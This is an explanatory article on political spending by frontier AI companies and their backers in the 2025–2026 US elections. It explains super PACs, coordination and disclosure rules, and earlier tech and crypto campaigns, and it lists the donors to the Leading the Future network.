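# Election Spending by Frontier AI Companies and Allied Groups in the United States

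## How companies and their executives can spend money on US elections

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In the 2025–2026 US election cycle, these companies, their executives and their investors became large political donors. The Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants much tighter limits on political money, put their gifts to industry-affiliated election groups at over $180 million by late September 2026 in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Most of the money went to two rival networks of committees and nonprofits. The groups in each network share leaders and donors and pass money among themselves. OpenAI's president and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz fund Leading the Future, which favours lighter regulation. Public First, whose main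 known donor is Anthropic, favours stronger safeguards.

The policy fight is about how strict the rules for these companies should be and whether Congress or the states should write them. A frontier safety law requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents or submit to outside checks. Congress has not passed one, but some states have, including New York with its RAISE Act. Preemption is a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. According to *Networks*, a page on the writer Molly White's spending tracker Tech Influence Watch, Leading the Future's chief aim is a single federal framework that would displace stronger state rules. Supporters of preemption usually argue that fifty sets of rules would slow the industry down. An early ad against Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, warned of a "chaotic patchwork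 of state rules", according to an NPR report on WYSU (2026). Opponents worry that Congress will cancel the state laws and replace them with something weaker, or with nothing.

### Direct gifts and the corporate PAC

A company may not give its own money to a candidate for Congress or the presidency or to a national party, but its employees may give theirs, within limits. An individual could give a candidate $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign finance reports and enforces the rules. Primary and general elections count separately, so an individual could give one candidate up to $7,000 over the cycle, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explained. An executive could also give a national party committee $44,300 a year for its general account.

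A company gives to candidates through a corporate PAC (political action committee), which it runs but its employees fund through voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year each. Once a PAC has enough donors and recipients to count as a "multicandidate" committee, it may give a candidate $5,000 per election, or $10,000 across a primary and a general. Anthropic registered a PAC, AnthroPAC, on 3 April 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that it would give to both parties. Corporate PACs are useful for goodwill and access, but the sums are small. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reported that one of Leading the Future's committees spent $747,550 supporting a single candidate in a Texas House primary in March 2026, where a corporate PAC could have given that candidate at most $5,000.

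### Citizens United, SpeechNow and the super PAC

Two court rulings in 2010 allow a committee to spend that much. The first involved Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation that had made a film critical of Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free to viewers shortly before the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations and unions from paying for such broadcasts, or for any message that expressly backed or opposed a federal candidate. The Supreme Court struck down this ban on 21 January 2010.

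The Court reasoned roughly as follows, according to the FEC's summary of the case. A law that restricts political speech needs a compelling justification. An earlier ruling had found one in the distorting effect of great corporate wealth, but the Court rejected that justification. The remaining one was preventing corruption, and the Court held that spending on a candidate's behalf does not corrupt the candidate if the spender acts independently. Such spending, called an independent expenditure, expressly supports or opposes a candidate without coordination with any campaign. The Court left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates and the disclosure rules. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* notes that eight of the nine justices upheld the disclosure rules, while only five joined the part on corporate spending.

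Two months later, SpeechNow extended the argument to gifts that fund independent spending. SpeechNow.org was a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent expenditures, but the law capped gifts to such a group at $5,000 a year. The trial court had sided with the government, concluding from the outside groups of the 2004 election that "nominally independent" organisations with close party ties were well placed to sell access to politicians. On 26 March 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, reasoning that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else. It struck down the cap but, according to the FEC's account of the ruling, left in place the duty to register and report donors.

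The result is the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited money to support or oppose candidates but may not give to them or coordinate with them. SpeechNow had planned to take money only from individuals, but the FEC's rules now let super PACs accept unlimited sums from corporations and unions too. A frontier AI developer that cannot legally give money to a candidate can therefore give $20 million to a super PAC that supports that candidate.

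### What counts as coordination

Since everything rests on independence, a great deal hangs on how the FEC defines its opposite. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets out a test in three parts, and an ad must meet all of them. Someone other than the campaign pays. The ad concerns the election, for instance because it names a House candidate and runs in the candidate's district within 90 days of the vote. And the sponsor and the campaign have dealt with each other in one of several listed ways:

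- the campaign requested the ad, or agreed when the sponsor suggested it;
- the campaign took a material part in decisions about its content, audience, timing or placement;
- the two sides discussed the campaign's plans or needs in substance;
- a vendor or former staff member who had worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days passed on useful inside information.

Super PACs may not contribute to candidates, and an ad coordinated with a candidate counts as a contribution. A super PAC can violate this rule even without a formal agreement with the candidate.

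The exceptions are broad, however. Under most of these standards, information from a public source does not count against the sponsor, so a campaign can post the messages it wants voters to hear on its website and a super PAC can base an ad on them. A vendor can work for both a campaign and an outside group if it keeps a written firewall between the two teams. A candidate may also answer an outside group's questions about policy, as long as nobody discusses campaign plans. A super PAC can therefore ask a candidate about preemption and then spend millions for or against that candidate. The test covers only dealings with candidates and parties, so two super PACs may plan together freely.

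On 30 June 2026, in a case brought by Republican Party committees, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) gives the Court's reasoning. Until then, in most House races, a national party could spend up to $65,300 this way on its nominee. In *NRSC v. FEC*, a client memo from the law firm Skadden, Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2026) expected parties to become more attractive to donors but thought talk of the end of super PACs "likely overblown", because super PACs, though still barred from coordinating with candidates, can take unlimited contributions, including from corporations. The ruling also left the limits on corporate PACs unchanged, as Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee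 v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes.

### Who has to name their donors

Super PACs must report independent expenditures to the FEC within 24 or 48 hours, but they have to disclose their donors only monthly or quarterly. Voters can therefore learn that a super PAC is attacking a candidate weeks before they can learn who paid for the attack, and a primary may take place in between.

The larger gap is the 501(c)(4) nonprofit, a tax-exempt advocacy organisation named after a section of the tax code. It may do some election work as long as that is not its main activity, and it generally does not have to name its donors. It can accept unlimited donations, including from companies. It can lobby, run issue ads, make its own independent expenditures (Citizens United is a 501(c)(4)) or give to a super PAC. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report lists the nonprofit as the donor,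 and the public usually cannot trace the money further. Both AI networks have a 501(c)(4). Build American AI is on Leading the Future's side, and Public First Action is on the other.

An ad that mentions a candidate without saying how to vote legally counts as an "electioneering communication" if it runs on television or radio within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election and reaches the candidate's voters. The sponsor must report it within 24 hours. But as Tech Influence Watch's *Frequently asked questions* explains, a company or nonprofit has to disclose only donors who gave specifically to pay for the ad, so donors who gave for general purposes stay anonymous.

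For most of this cycle nobody could enforce any of it. The FEC needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and it had only two during the midterms. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, counted 19 months without a quorum and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties. Staff could still process reports, publish data and accept complaints, according to the FEC's *FY 2026 Mgmt Challenges*, which is why the spending figures exist at all. A Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees on a party-line vote on 1 December 2026, and the full Senate was due to vote on 7 December, more than a month after the election. Even a working commission often deadlocks along party lines. (SpeechNow had a brush with the same problem. The group asked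 the FEC for an opinion in 2007, and the commission, down to two members, could not give one.)

### State committees and ballot measures

The federal limits do not apply to candidates for governor or a state legislature. Each state sets its own limits, which vary widely, according to *FEC Raises Individual Federal Contribution Limits for 2025-2026 Election Cycle*, a client note from the law firm Wiley. Some states let companies give directly to candidates or parties. The distinction between coordinated and independent spending also exists at state level. In California, an ad that a third party coordinates with a candidate may count as a contribution, according to the *Candidate Information Guide* from the FPPC, the state's campaign finance regulator. State committees file with state agencies, so their money mostly does not appear in FEC data. This is a serious omission for AI, because the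 frontier safety laws are state laws.

A ballot measure puts a proposed law directly to voters. It involves no candidate who could be corrupted, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that states may not stop companies from spending on such votes. A company can therefore fund a ballot measure committee openly and without limit. It can also pay to put its own proposal on the ballot, then use the threat of a public vote to bargain with legislators.

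### Five figures that are easy to confuse

News reports on AI money often treat different kinds of totals as equivalent. There are at least five kinds. Money *pledged* is what a donor or group has promised. Money *raised* has arrived from outside the network. Money *transferred* has moved from one committee in the network to another. Money *spent on races* has paid for ads, mail or canvassing for or against candidates. Money *left in the bank* is cash on hand at the date of the last report.

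Transfers between committees cause most of the trouble, as a hypothetical example shows. A donor announces a $15 million gift to a network of three super PACs and by summer has paid $10 million, all to the lead committee. The lead committee spends $0.5 million on staff and polling. It transfers $4 million to a sister committee for Democratic races and $3 million to another for Republican races, and both buy ads.

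| $ million | Lead committee | Democratic races | Republican races | Sum of the three reports | Network as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 10 |
| Transferred to sister committees | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Staff and polling | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ads in races | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| All money out | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 13 | 6 |
| Left in the bank | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

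The network raised $10 million and spent $5.5 million on races. Adding up the three committees' reports gives $17 million in receipts and $13 million in outgoings. Every entry in the reports is correct, but these totals count $7 million twice.

The same double counting can occur with real filings. The FEC's *Top 50 Independent Expenditure-Only Political Committees (Super PACs) by Receipts* (2026) lists $50.3 million for Leading the Future in 2025, $5.5 million for Think Big and $5.25 million for American Mission. Leading the Future funds the other two, which are its committees for Democratic and Republican races respectively, so most or all of their combined $10.75 million is probably already included in its $50.3 million. Ballotpedia's *Our methodology on ballot measure campaign finance* excludes contributions between committees to avoid counting the same money twice.

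Announced fundraising totals can also be much higher than the amounts reported to the FEC or spent. In April 2026 Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, while its lead committee reported $25 million for the first quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). With its 2025 receipts included, the committee's filings total about $75 million. The rest may have gone to the nonprofit, which does not report its income to the FEC, or may have included pledges that donors had not yet paid, but outsiders cannot tell. By the end of June the two biggest AI groups had spent at least $44 million on 40 candidates, though they said they had raised more than $200 million, according to a CNBC analysis posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

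The money a committee has "left" can be measured in two ways. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) took its July figure, a bank balance, from FEC filings. At about the same time, Tech Influence Watch showed $51.2 million "remaining" for the Leading the Future network. That is almost exactly the network's receipts ($75.8 million) minus its independent expenditures ($24.7 million), so it seems to exclude spending on staff, consultants and anything else that is not a campaign ad. The bank balance is the better guide to what a committee can still spend.

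### The two public trackers

Two free websites turn FEC filings into running totals. One is the AI Campaign Finance Tracker, which Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, launched in March 2026. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the site follows a hand-picked list of committees with known ties to the AI industry and groups those that share funding into "ecosystems." It counts the committees' independent expenditures, transfers between them, and donations from people who list an AI company as their employer. The site updates every six hours, and its front page sorts the money into "pro-innovation" (Leading the Future's side) and "pro-safety" (Public First's).

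Tech Influence Watch is older and covers more spending. White began it in 2024 as Follow the Crypto, a record of the cryptocurrency industry's election spending, and added AI in 2026 because many of the donors and strategists were the same people. She counts money that reaches crypto and AI committees, as well as money that companies, executives and major investors in those industries give to anyone, including ordinary party committees. White explains in *Colophon* that a gift is listed under a company's name if the company made it or if the donor lists the company as their employer. The figure for OpenAI can therefore include an executive's personal donations.

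That is why the totals differ so much. In spring 2026 Transformer's front page showed $11.7 million, all of it independent expenditures by AI committees. In June White, in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, reported more than $400 million. The later date explains only a little of the difference. Her total covers contributions from two industries, whether or not the money has been spent, and includes $85.2 million from Elon Musk and $93.5 million from Andreessen Horowitz, which gives to crypto committees as well as AI ones. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), also from June, lists over $237 million raised and $54 million spent across 17 committees, based on FEC data, tax filings and other public sources. Independent expenditures are the right measure of how much AI money reached a given race, while White's broader total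 is a better measure of the donors' political influence.

Both trackers cover only federal races and miss most undisclosed money, so some entries show groups spending more than they raised. Tech Influence Watch's mid-2026 page, for example, listed Public First's three super PACs as having raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. White attributes such mismatches mainly to reporting dates, since ad spending appears in the record within two days and donations can take months.

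Neither site is neutral. Transformer's publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, and Transformer discloses this. White takes no industry funding and is openly hostile to both networks; she writes that Public First "claims" to be pushing for safety. These positions have little effect on the dollar amounts, which anyone can check against the filings, but they do affect the labels. When Anthropic's money helps a candidate through Public First's committees, Transformer labels it "pro-safety" money and White labels it AI industry money.

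## Earlier campaigns by technology companies and investors, 2015 to 2024

Before AI companies did, other technology companies spent heavily on elections when regulation threatened their business. Airbnb spent on a ballot measure campaign in 2015, as did Uber, Lyft and DoorDash in 2020. Cryptocurrency donors then spent money on races for Congress, with a costly failure in 2022 and apparent success in 2024. Campaign Legal Center sees the 2024 crypto campaign as the model for the AI donors of 2026. Duong notes in *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* (2026) that some of the donors are the same, including Andreessen Horowitz.

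### Airbnb and Proposition F, 2015

Proposition F, a ballot measure in Airbnb's home city of San Francisco, would have capped short-term rentals at 75 days a year, made hosts and Airbnb report regularly to the city, and let neighbours sue over violations, according to BuzzFeed News' *Airbnb Is Beating Regulations On Its Home Turf In San Francisco*. Airbnb put $8.4 million into defeating it (Kokalitcheva, 2015). The measure's supporters raised about $800,000, according to Hamilton and Romney in *Measure To Restrict Airbnb Rentals Loses In San Francisco*. Airbnb was worried that a loss at home could encourage activists elsewhere to try the same thing.

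Airbnb had recently hired Chris Lehane, a former White House crisis manager who is now OpenAI's head of global affairs, to lead its policy work. He was senior adviser to the campaign, and the consultant Patrick Hannan managed it. In Campaigns & Elections' *How Airbnb Became A Mobilizing Tool In A Tech-Powered Victory*, the campaign's consultants wrote that their polling had found no single argument that would defeat the measure. They instead raised smaller doubts about data sharing, lawsuits and neighbours spying on each other, and called the measure "too extreme". About 200,000 people voted on the measure. The campaign made more than 225,000 phone calls and 235,000 door-to-door visits, according to The Next Web's *Airbnb spent $8m to campaign against limiting its service in San Francisco* (2015).

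San Francisco voters rejected the initiative to restrict short-term rentals by 55.6% to 44.4%, according to the final count in Ballotpedia's *City of San Francisco Initiative to Restrict Short Term Rentals (November 2015)*. Airbnb had spent about $75 per "no" vote. The "no" campaign's consultants wrote that they had needed to win over early "yes" voters. This suggests the money mattered, though consultants have an interest in thinking so.

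Defeating the ballot measure did not stop the city's supervisors from voting in 2016 to fine platforms that listed unregistered hosts. Airbnb sued, then settled in 2017 and agreed to help enforce registration.

### Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Proposition 22, 2020

The ride and delivery companies went further and wrote a law of their own. In 2019 California had passed Assembly Bill 5, which put a strict test for contractor status into state law, as JD Supra explains. To treat a worker as a contractor, a company has to show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade in the same kind of work. Uber would struggle to show that driving passengers is outside its usual business. If its drivers were employees, it would owe them overtime, sick leave and a minimum wage.

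Proposition 22, on the ballot in November 2020, exempted app-based drivers from that test but guaranteed them minimum earnings and gave a health insurance subsidy to those who worked enough hours. The companies spent $200 million supporting it and labour unions spent about $20 million opposing it, a state record at the time, according to CBS News' *California app-based drivers to remain as contractors*. Nearly 10 million people voted for it, about 58% of the total, according to Fox Rothschild's *Proposition 22 Survives* (2024).

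A union and a group of drivers sued in January 2021 to overturn Proposition 22. They argued mainly that voters could not remove drivers from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees who get hurt on the job, because California's constitution gives the legislature the power to create a complete workers' compensation system. A trial judge agreed that year and struck the measure down. An appeals court reversed most of that decision in 2023, and the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld Proposition 22 on 25 July 2024, holding that the constitution does not stop voters from also passing laws on workers' compensation.

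This campaign produced a more direct return than any other described here. The companies paid for it and got the text they had drafted, which no legislator could amend before the vote, and the legislature cannot simply repeal a law that voters have passed. The benefit to drivers is more doubtful. Insurance Journal (2024) cites a University of California, Berkeley study that put the median pay of passenger drivers at $5.97 an hour before tips, after counting waiting time, fuel and wear on the car. The union next sought the right to organise drivers as contractors.

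### Protect Our Future and Carrick Flynn, 2022

Protect Our Future, a super PAC active in the 2022 congressional primaries, said its purpose was to protect the public from pandemics, whereas the two campaigns above each defended a business. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and worry a great deal about catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

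The committee's largest expenditure supported Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked on artificial intelligence and disaster relief, and made pandemic prevention his priority. Protect Our Future spent $11.4 million on his behalf, the most any single PAC had ever spent for a candidate in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022). He lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, by about two to one.

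Spending on Flynn's behalf totaled $14 million, or more than $1,200 per vote. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) blames his loss on his campaign as much as on the money. Flynn did little of the usual campaigning, never tried to meet the mayor of the district's largest city, and alienated environmentalists, who matter in an Oregon Democratic primary. Local Democrats recognized his name from advertising but knew little about him.

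The spending also caused resentment. Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022) reported that the committee spent $813,000 in the last days before the vote on an ad against Salinas, its first attack on any candidate. House Majority PAC, which works to elect House Democrats, had also supported Flynn, and its spokesman gave electability as the main reason, according to HuffPost. After the primary, a Salinas supporter posted *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6* on the effective altruists' own forum. The supporter complained that Salinas's backers had needed to draw heavily on their resources to answer a flood of ads, some of them untrue, and that she now faced a wealthy Republican in a tight race. Salinas, whom the donors had spent a record sum opposing, won that race and a seat in Congress.

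Some of the money spent on Flynn came from Protect Our Future through Justice Unites Us, a super PAC whose stated mission was to support Asian Americans in politics. Justice Unites Us spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. It reported the spending in April but did not have to name Protect Our Future as its donor until after the primary.

No later policy could be credited to the campaign, and FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The Justice Department alleged that FTX and its sister firm had put $100 million into the 2022 elections through straw donors, people who gave the company's money in their own names. Torres-Spelliscy, in *The Results of the Crypto Bro Elections*, notes that two of Bankman-Fried's associates pleaded guilty to their part in this. Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud but never stood trial on the campaign finance allegations. One primary with a weak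 candidate is limited evidence of what money can do, but it does show that donors promoting a cause can antagonise the people they need just as easily as donors promoting a product can.

### Fairshake, 2023 to 2024

*Move Fast and Break Everything* (Ferguson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says the collapse of FTX left the crypto industry "politically radioactive". The industry was also fighting the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investments and policed crypto aggressively under President Biden. In March 2023 a new super PAC, Fairshake, registered with the FEC.

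Fairshake raised $162.5 million for the 2024 cycle, according to the filings collected in Citation Needed's *FairShake*. More than four-fifths came from three sources: the crypto exchange Coinbase and its staff ($46.5 million), the payments company Ripple Labs ($45 million) and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz ($44 million). Fairshake spent $40.7 million itself and transferred $64.25 million to other crypto committees. Its two affiliates were Defend American Jobs, which supported Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supported Democrats. Leading the Future later copied this structure, and Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman, became one of its leaders.

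Crypto committees concentrated their money on a few races. The eight largest amounts for or against a single candidate, from Follow the Crypto's *Elections*, were:

| Candidate | Race | Spending ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Moreno (R) | Senate, Ohio | 40.1 for | Won |
| Elissa Slotkin (D) | Senate, Michigan | 10.0 for | Won |
| Katie Porter (D) | Senate, California | 10.0 against | Lost in primary |
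| Ruben Gallego (D) | Senate, Arizona | 10.0 for | Won |
| Dan Helmer (D) | House, Virginia | 4.0 for | Lost in primary |
| Jim Justice (R) | Senate, West Virginia | 3.0 for | Won |
| Jim Banks (R) | Senate, Indiana | 3.0 for | Won |
| Michelle Steel (R) | House, California | 2.8 for | Lost |

The first four took about $70 million, more than half of the roughly $135 million that the industry spent.

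Porter, a House member known for questioning bankers aggressively, was the first prominent target. She had taken no real position on crypto, but according to a FactCheck.org profile, *Fairshake* (2024), the super PAC reportedly saw her as a likely ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of the industry. Porter lost in the March 2024 primary and said that billionaires' money had beaten her. Fortune (2024) reported that a spokesperson for one crypto super PAC responded by thanking her for the compliment.

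Sherrod Brown of Ohio was a more obvious target because he chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which crypto bills have to pass through, and was openly sceptical of the industry. The ads that helped to beat him mostly promoted his opponent, Moreno, a businessman who had worked in blockchain, the technology behind crypto. Across the country, the industry's ads were generally about subjects other than crypto, according to Newsio's *Crypto’s $245 million campaign finance operation filled airwaves with ads* (2024).

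*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) describes a model in which a super PAC builds an enormous war chest, uses it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and gives generously to allies or possible allies in both parties. The punishment is meant mainly to deter other politicians. Few voters choose a senator based on crypto policy, so a politician gains little by opposing the industry. If doing so also carries a small chance of $10 million in hostile ads, the safe choice is to go along, or at least keep quiet. To maintain the threat, the super PAC needs only one or two well-known examples and a large, public bank balance.

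Fairshake and its affiliates had more than $140 million ready for 2026 while Congress was still debating crypto bills in 2025. That year Vlasto, speaking for an affiliated nonprofit, called legislation on the structure of crypto markets "the most important vote members will take this Congress". Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group whose grades crypto firms use when choosing candidates, planned to grade incumbents mainly on their votes for the industry's bills. Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) reported that Protect Progress spent nearly $5 million in 2026 to unseat Al Green, a long-serving Texas Democrat.

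### Did Fairshake buy crypto law?

On 18 July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The law requires issuers to back them with safe, short-term assets. It gave the industry the legal footing it badly wanted, and 102 House Democrats voted for it. Many people in Washington concluded that the industry's election spending had secured the law. Tim Scott, the Republican who took over Brown's committee, told a crypto conference that the industry "put Bernie Moreno in the Senate".

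The usual evidence is the win rate. Of the 58 candidates whom the network supported in the 2024 general election, 53 won, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The order in which the results came in helps to interpret that rate. Three days after the election, Bloomberg Law's *Crypto's $135 Million Campaign Is Undefeated in 48 Races So Far* (2024) reported 48 wins out of 48. All five defeats must have come among the last ten or so races, which were mostly close, so the network won only about half of those.

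Most of the other winners were never in much danger of losing. Fairshake mostly supported primary candidates in safe districts, where the primary winner can expect to win in November, according to a CoinDesk report reposted by cryptonewz (2024). Follow the Crypto's figures show that nine of the winners received between $106,000 and $127,000 each, about $1 million in total, while the five House candidates who lost in November received $9.5 million. The nine included Tom Emmer, one of the House Republican leaders, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, neither of whom needed the money to win. A win rate counts Emmer's re-election the same as Moreno's victory. It also leaves out candidates such as Helmer, who lost in primaries and so were not on the November ballot.

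Crypto money may still have decided who won the seat in safe districts with close primaries. Yassamin Ansari, who received $1.4 million in crypto support, won her Democratic primary in Arizona by fewer than 50 votes. Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, credits Fairshake with a pivotal role in House races in Arizona, Texas and Washington, where it spent early and heavily.

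Mueller found that in other races the network often followed another group's spending. The pro-Israel group AIPAC, its staff or its super PAC also spent money in 61 of the 65 races in which Fairshake's committees spent. AIPAC's super PAC began its $9.9 million campaign against Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat, a month before Fairshake added $2.1 million. One person with knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations told Mueller that it entered some races to get the headline, because the result "might be a sure thing". Fairshake denied this. Considerable overlap was to be expected, since AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates. But the overlap does not explain the races for which Fairshake became known. AIPAC spent nothing against Brown or Porter, although it gave $5 million to a super PAC supporting Adam Schiff, who won Porter's race.

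Porter would probably have lost without the industry's spending, since she finished a distant third. The $40 million spent in Ohio is more likely to have affected the result, because it bought a lot of advertising and Brown lost narrowly. But Trump, who had endorsed Moreno, carried the state comfortably on the same day. Even if Brown had won, Scott would have taken over the committee, because Republicans had won enough other seats to control the Senate.

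The change of president probably mattered more than any Senate race. Under Biden, the White House and the SEC were hostile to crypto, and most House Democrats followed their lead when crypto bills came up in 2024. Trump promised to make the country a crypto capital, appointed a former adviser to the industry to run the SEC, and pardoned the founders of two crypto exchanges. He also had his own crypto token, and his sons had a crypto company. Money played a part here too, since crypto executives helped Trump's campaign, but Fairshake was not responsible for that. The GENIUS Act's leading Senate sponsors, Bill Hagerty, Cynthia Lummis and Tim Scott, were all in the Senate before Fairshake existed. According to Ferguson and colleagues, the large banks did not fight the bill hard, partly because it appeared to stop stablecoins from competing with bank deposits by paying interest.

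Republicans would therefore have supported crypto legislation in 2025 even without Fairshake. To examine why so many Democrats joined them, Ferguson and colleagues built a statistical model of the votes of 212 House Democrats. They compared the crypto money each member had received since the 2022 cycle with the member's ideology and the make-up of the member's district. The money included direct gifts and outside spending, minus any spent against the member.

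Each additional $1,000 of crypto money was associated with 0.2% higher odds of a "yes" vote on the GENIUS Act, which compounds to about 22% for $100,000. More than half of House Democrats had received less than $10,000, so the estimated effect of money was tiny for most of them. Ideology was a much stronger predictor. In the model, moving 0.1 towards the conservative end of a scale from −1 to 1 multiplied the odds by about 2.7, as much as roughly $500,000 of crypto money. Members from districts with more high-income households were also more likely to vote yes, as were those from districts with more Hispanic residents, possibly because supporters promoted crypto as a cheap way to send money abroad.

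These results are hard to read as proof that donations bought votes, because donors give to people who already agree with them and the model cannot separate that from money that changes minds. Slotkin, for example, had voted for a crypto bill before the industry spent $10 million on her Senate race (Lang 2024). The study may also miss the main effect. If the tactic works, some Democrats who received nothing voted yes for fear of being targeted as Porter was. Those votes are successes for Fairshake, but the data show them only as yes votes without spending. Nobody has found a good way to count them.

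The fate of the industry's second bill suggests that fear had limits. The Clarity Act would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would get most of it. Critics saw this as a way to escape serious scrutiny, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). The House passed a version in July 2025 with 78 Democratic votes. In May 2026, when Fairshake had $165 million, Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee opposed the bill 9–2, as Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) reported. On 15 September, a motion to take it up in the full Senate, which needed 60 votes, got 49, according to EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026).

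Fairshake probably made it easier for Democrats to support a fairly modest bill that the president wanted and the banks tolerated, but "bought" is too strong. When the bill was bigger and most Senate Democrats objected to its substance, an even larger campaign fund did not win over enough of them. The punishment of Brown was also temporary. He won back a Senate seat in November 2026 although crypto committees had spent more than $60 million to stop him, according to Lang and Price (2026), in *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins*.

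## Leading the Future: donors, strategy and record in the primaries

Leading the Future set out to do for AI what Fairshake had done for crypto. Its founders announced it in late August 2025, shortly after the Senate dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported. The House had passed the moratorium, but senators of both parties objected. The network would have $100 million, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). It would support friendly candidates from both parties in state and federal races and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

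Two political consultants run Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, the Fairshake spokesman, previously worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and runs Targeted Victory, a conservative consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee.

### The case for one national rule

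NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls the network's proposed "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. In the CNBC analysis that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted, Vlasto denied that the network opposed state laws and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act. The network backed that bill only after the governor had negotiated a weaker version.

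At the launch, Vlasto and Moffatt warned that their opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation". Because a developer sells the same model in every state, one large state with strict rules can in practice set the rules for the whole country. The network's other main argument is about China. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that bad policy risked "ceding the future of AI", and with it America's economic strength and national security. Vlasto has also said that Congress should act soon because companies and the public are adopting the technology quickly.

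The patchwork argument supports a strict federal law as much as a lenient one, since either would be uniform. Even Alex Mealer, a Texas Republican whom the rival network supported, told The Texas Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform regulations across the country. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural once Washington had its own comprehensive approach. So the disagreement is about what Congress would put in place of the state laws. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is what critics of preemption fear. Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, said both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing".

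The argument about China depends on how much the rules would slow American developers. A ban on training large models would slow them a great deal, but publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents probably costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The argument is therefore much weaker against most of the frontier safety laws that states have passed.

Other critics object to the spending itself. Campaign Legal Center argues that when an industry's biggest companies and investors dominate the debate over their own regulation, they drown out everyone else. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. Axios reported that advocacy groups wrote to a group of Democrats in April 2026, urging them to refuse the network's help. They listed rising costs, harm to children and lost jobs among voters' worries. According to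 Common Dreams, the progressive group Demand Progress set up a website, AI Money Watch, to show voters which candidates the network was helping.

### The donors

Nearly all the money in the network's super PACs came from two venture capitalists and one married couple. The outside gifts that Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and NOTUS list from FEC filings are:

| Donor | Connection | Recipient | $ million |
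|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | 25.0 |
| Ben Horowitz | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | 25.0 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Leading the Future | 12.5 |
| Anna Brockman | Married to Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | 12.5 |
| Ron Conway | Founder of the investment firm SV Angel | Think Big | 0.5 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of Palantir | American Mission | 0.25 |
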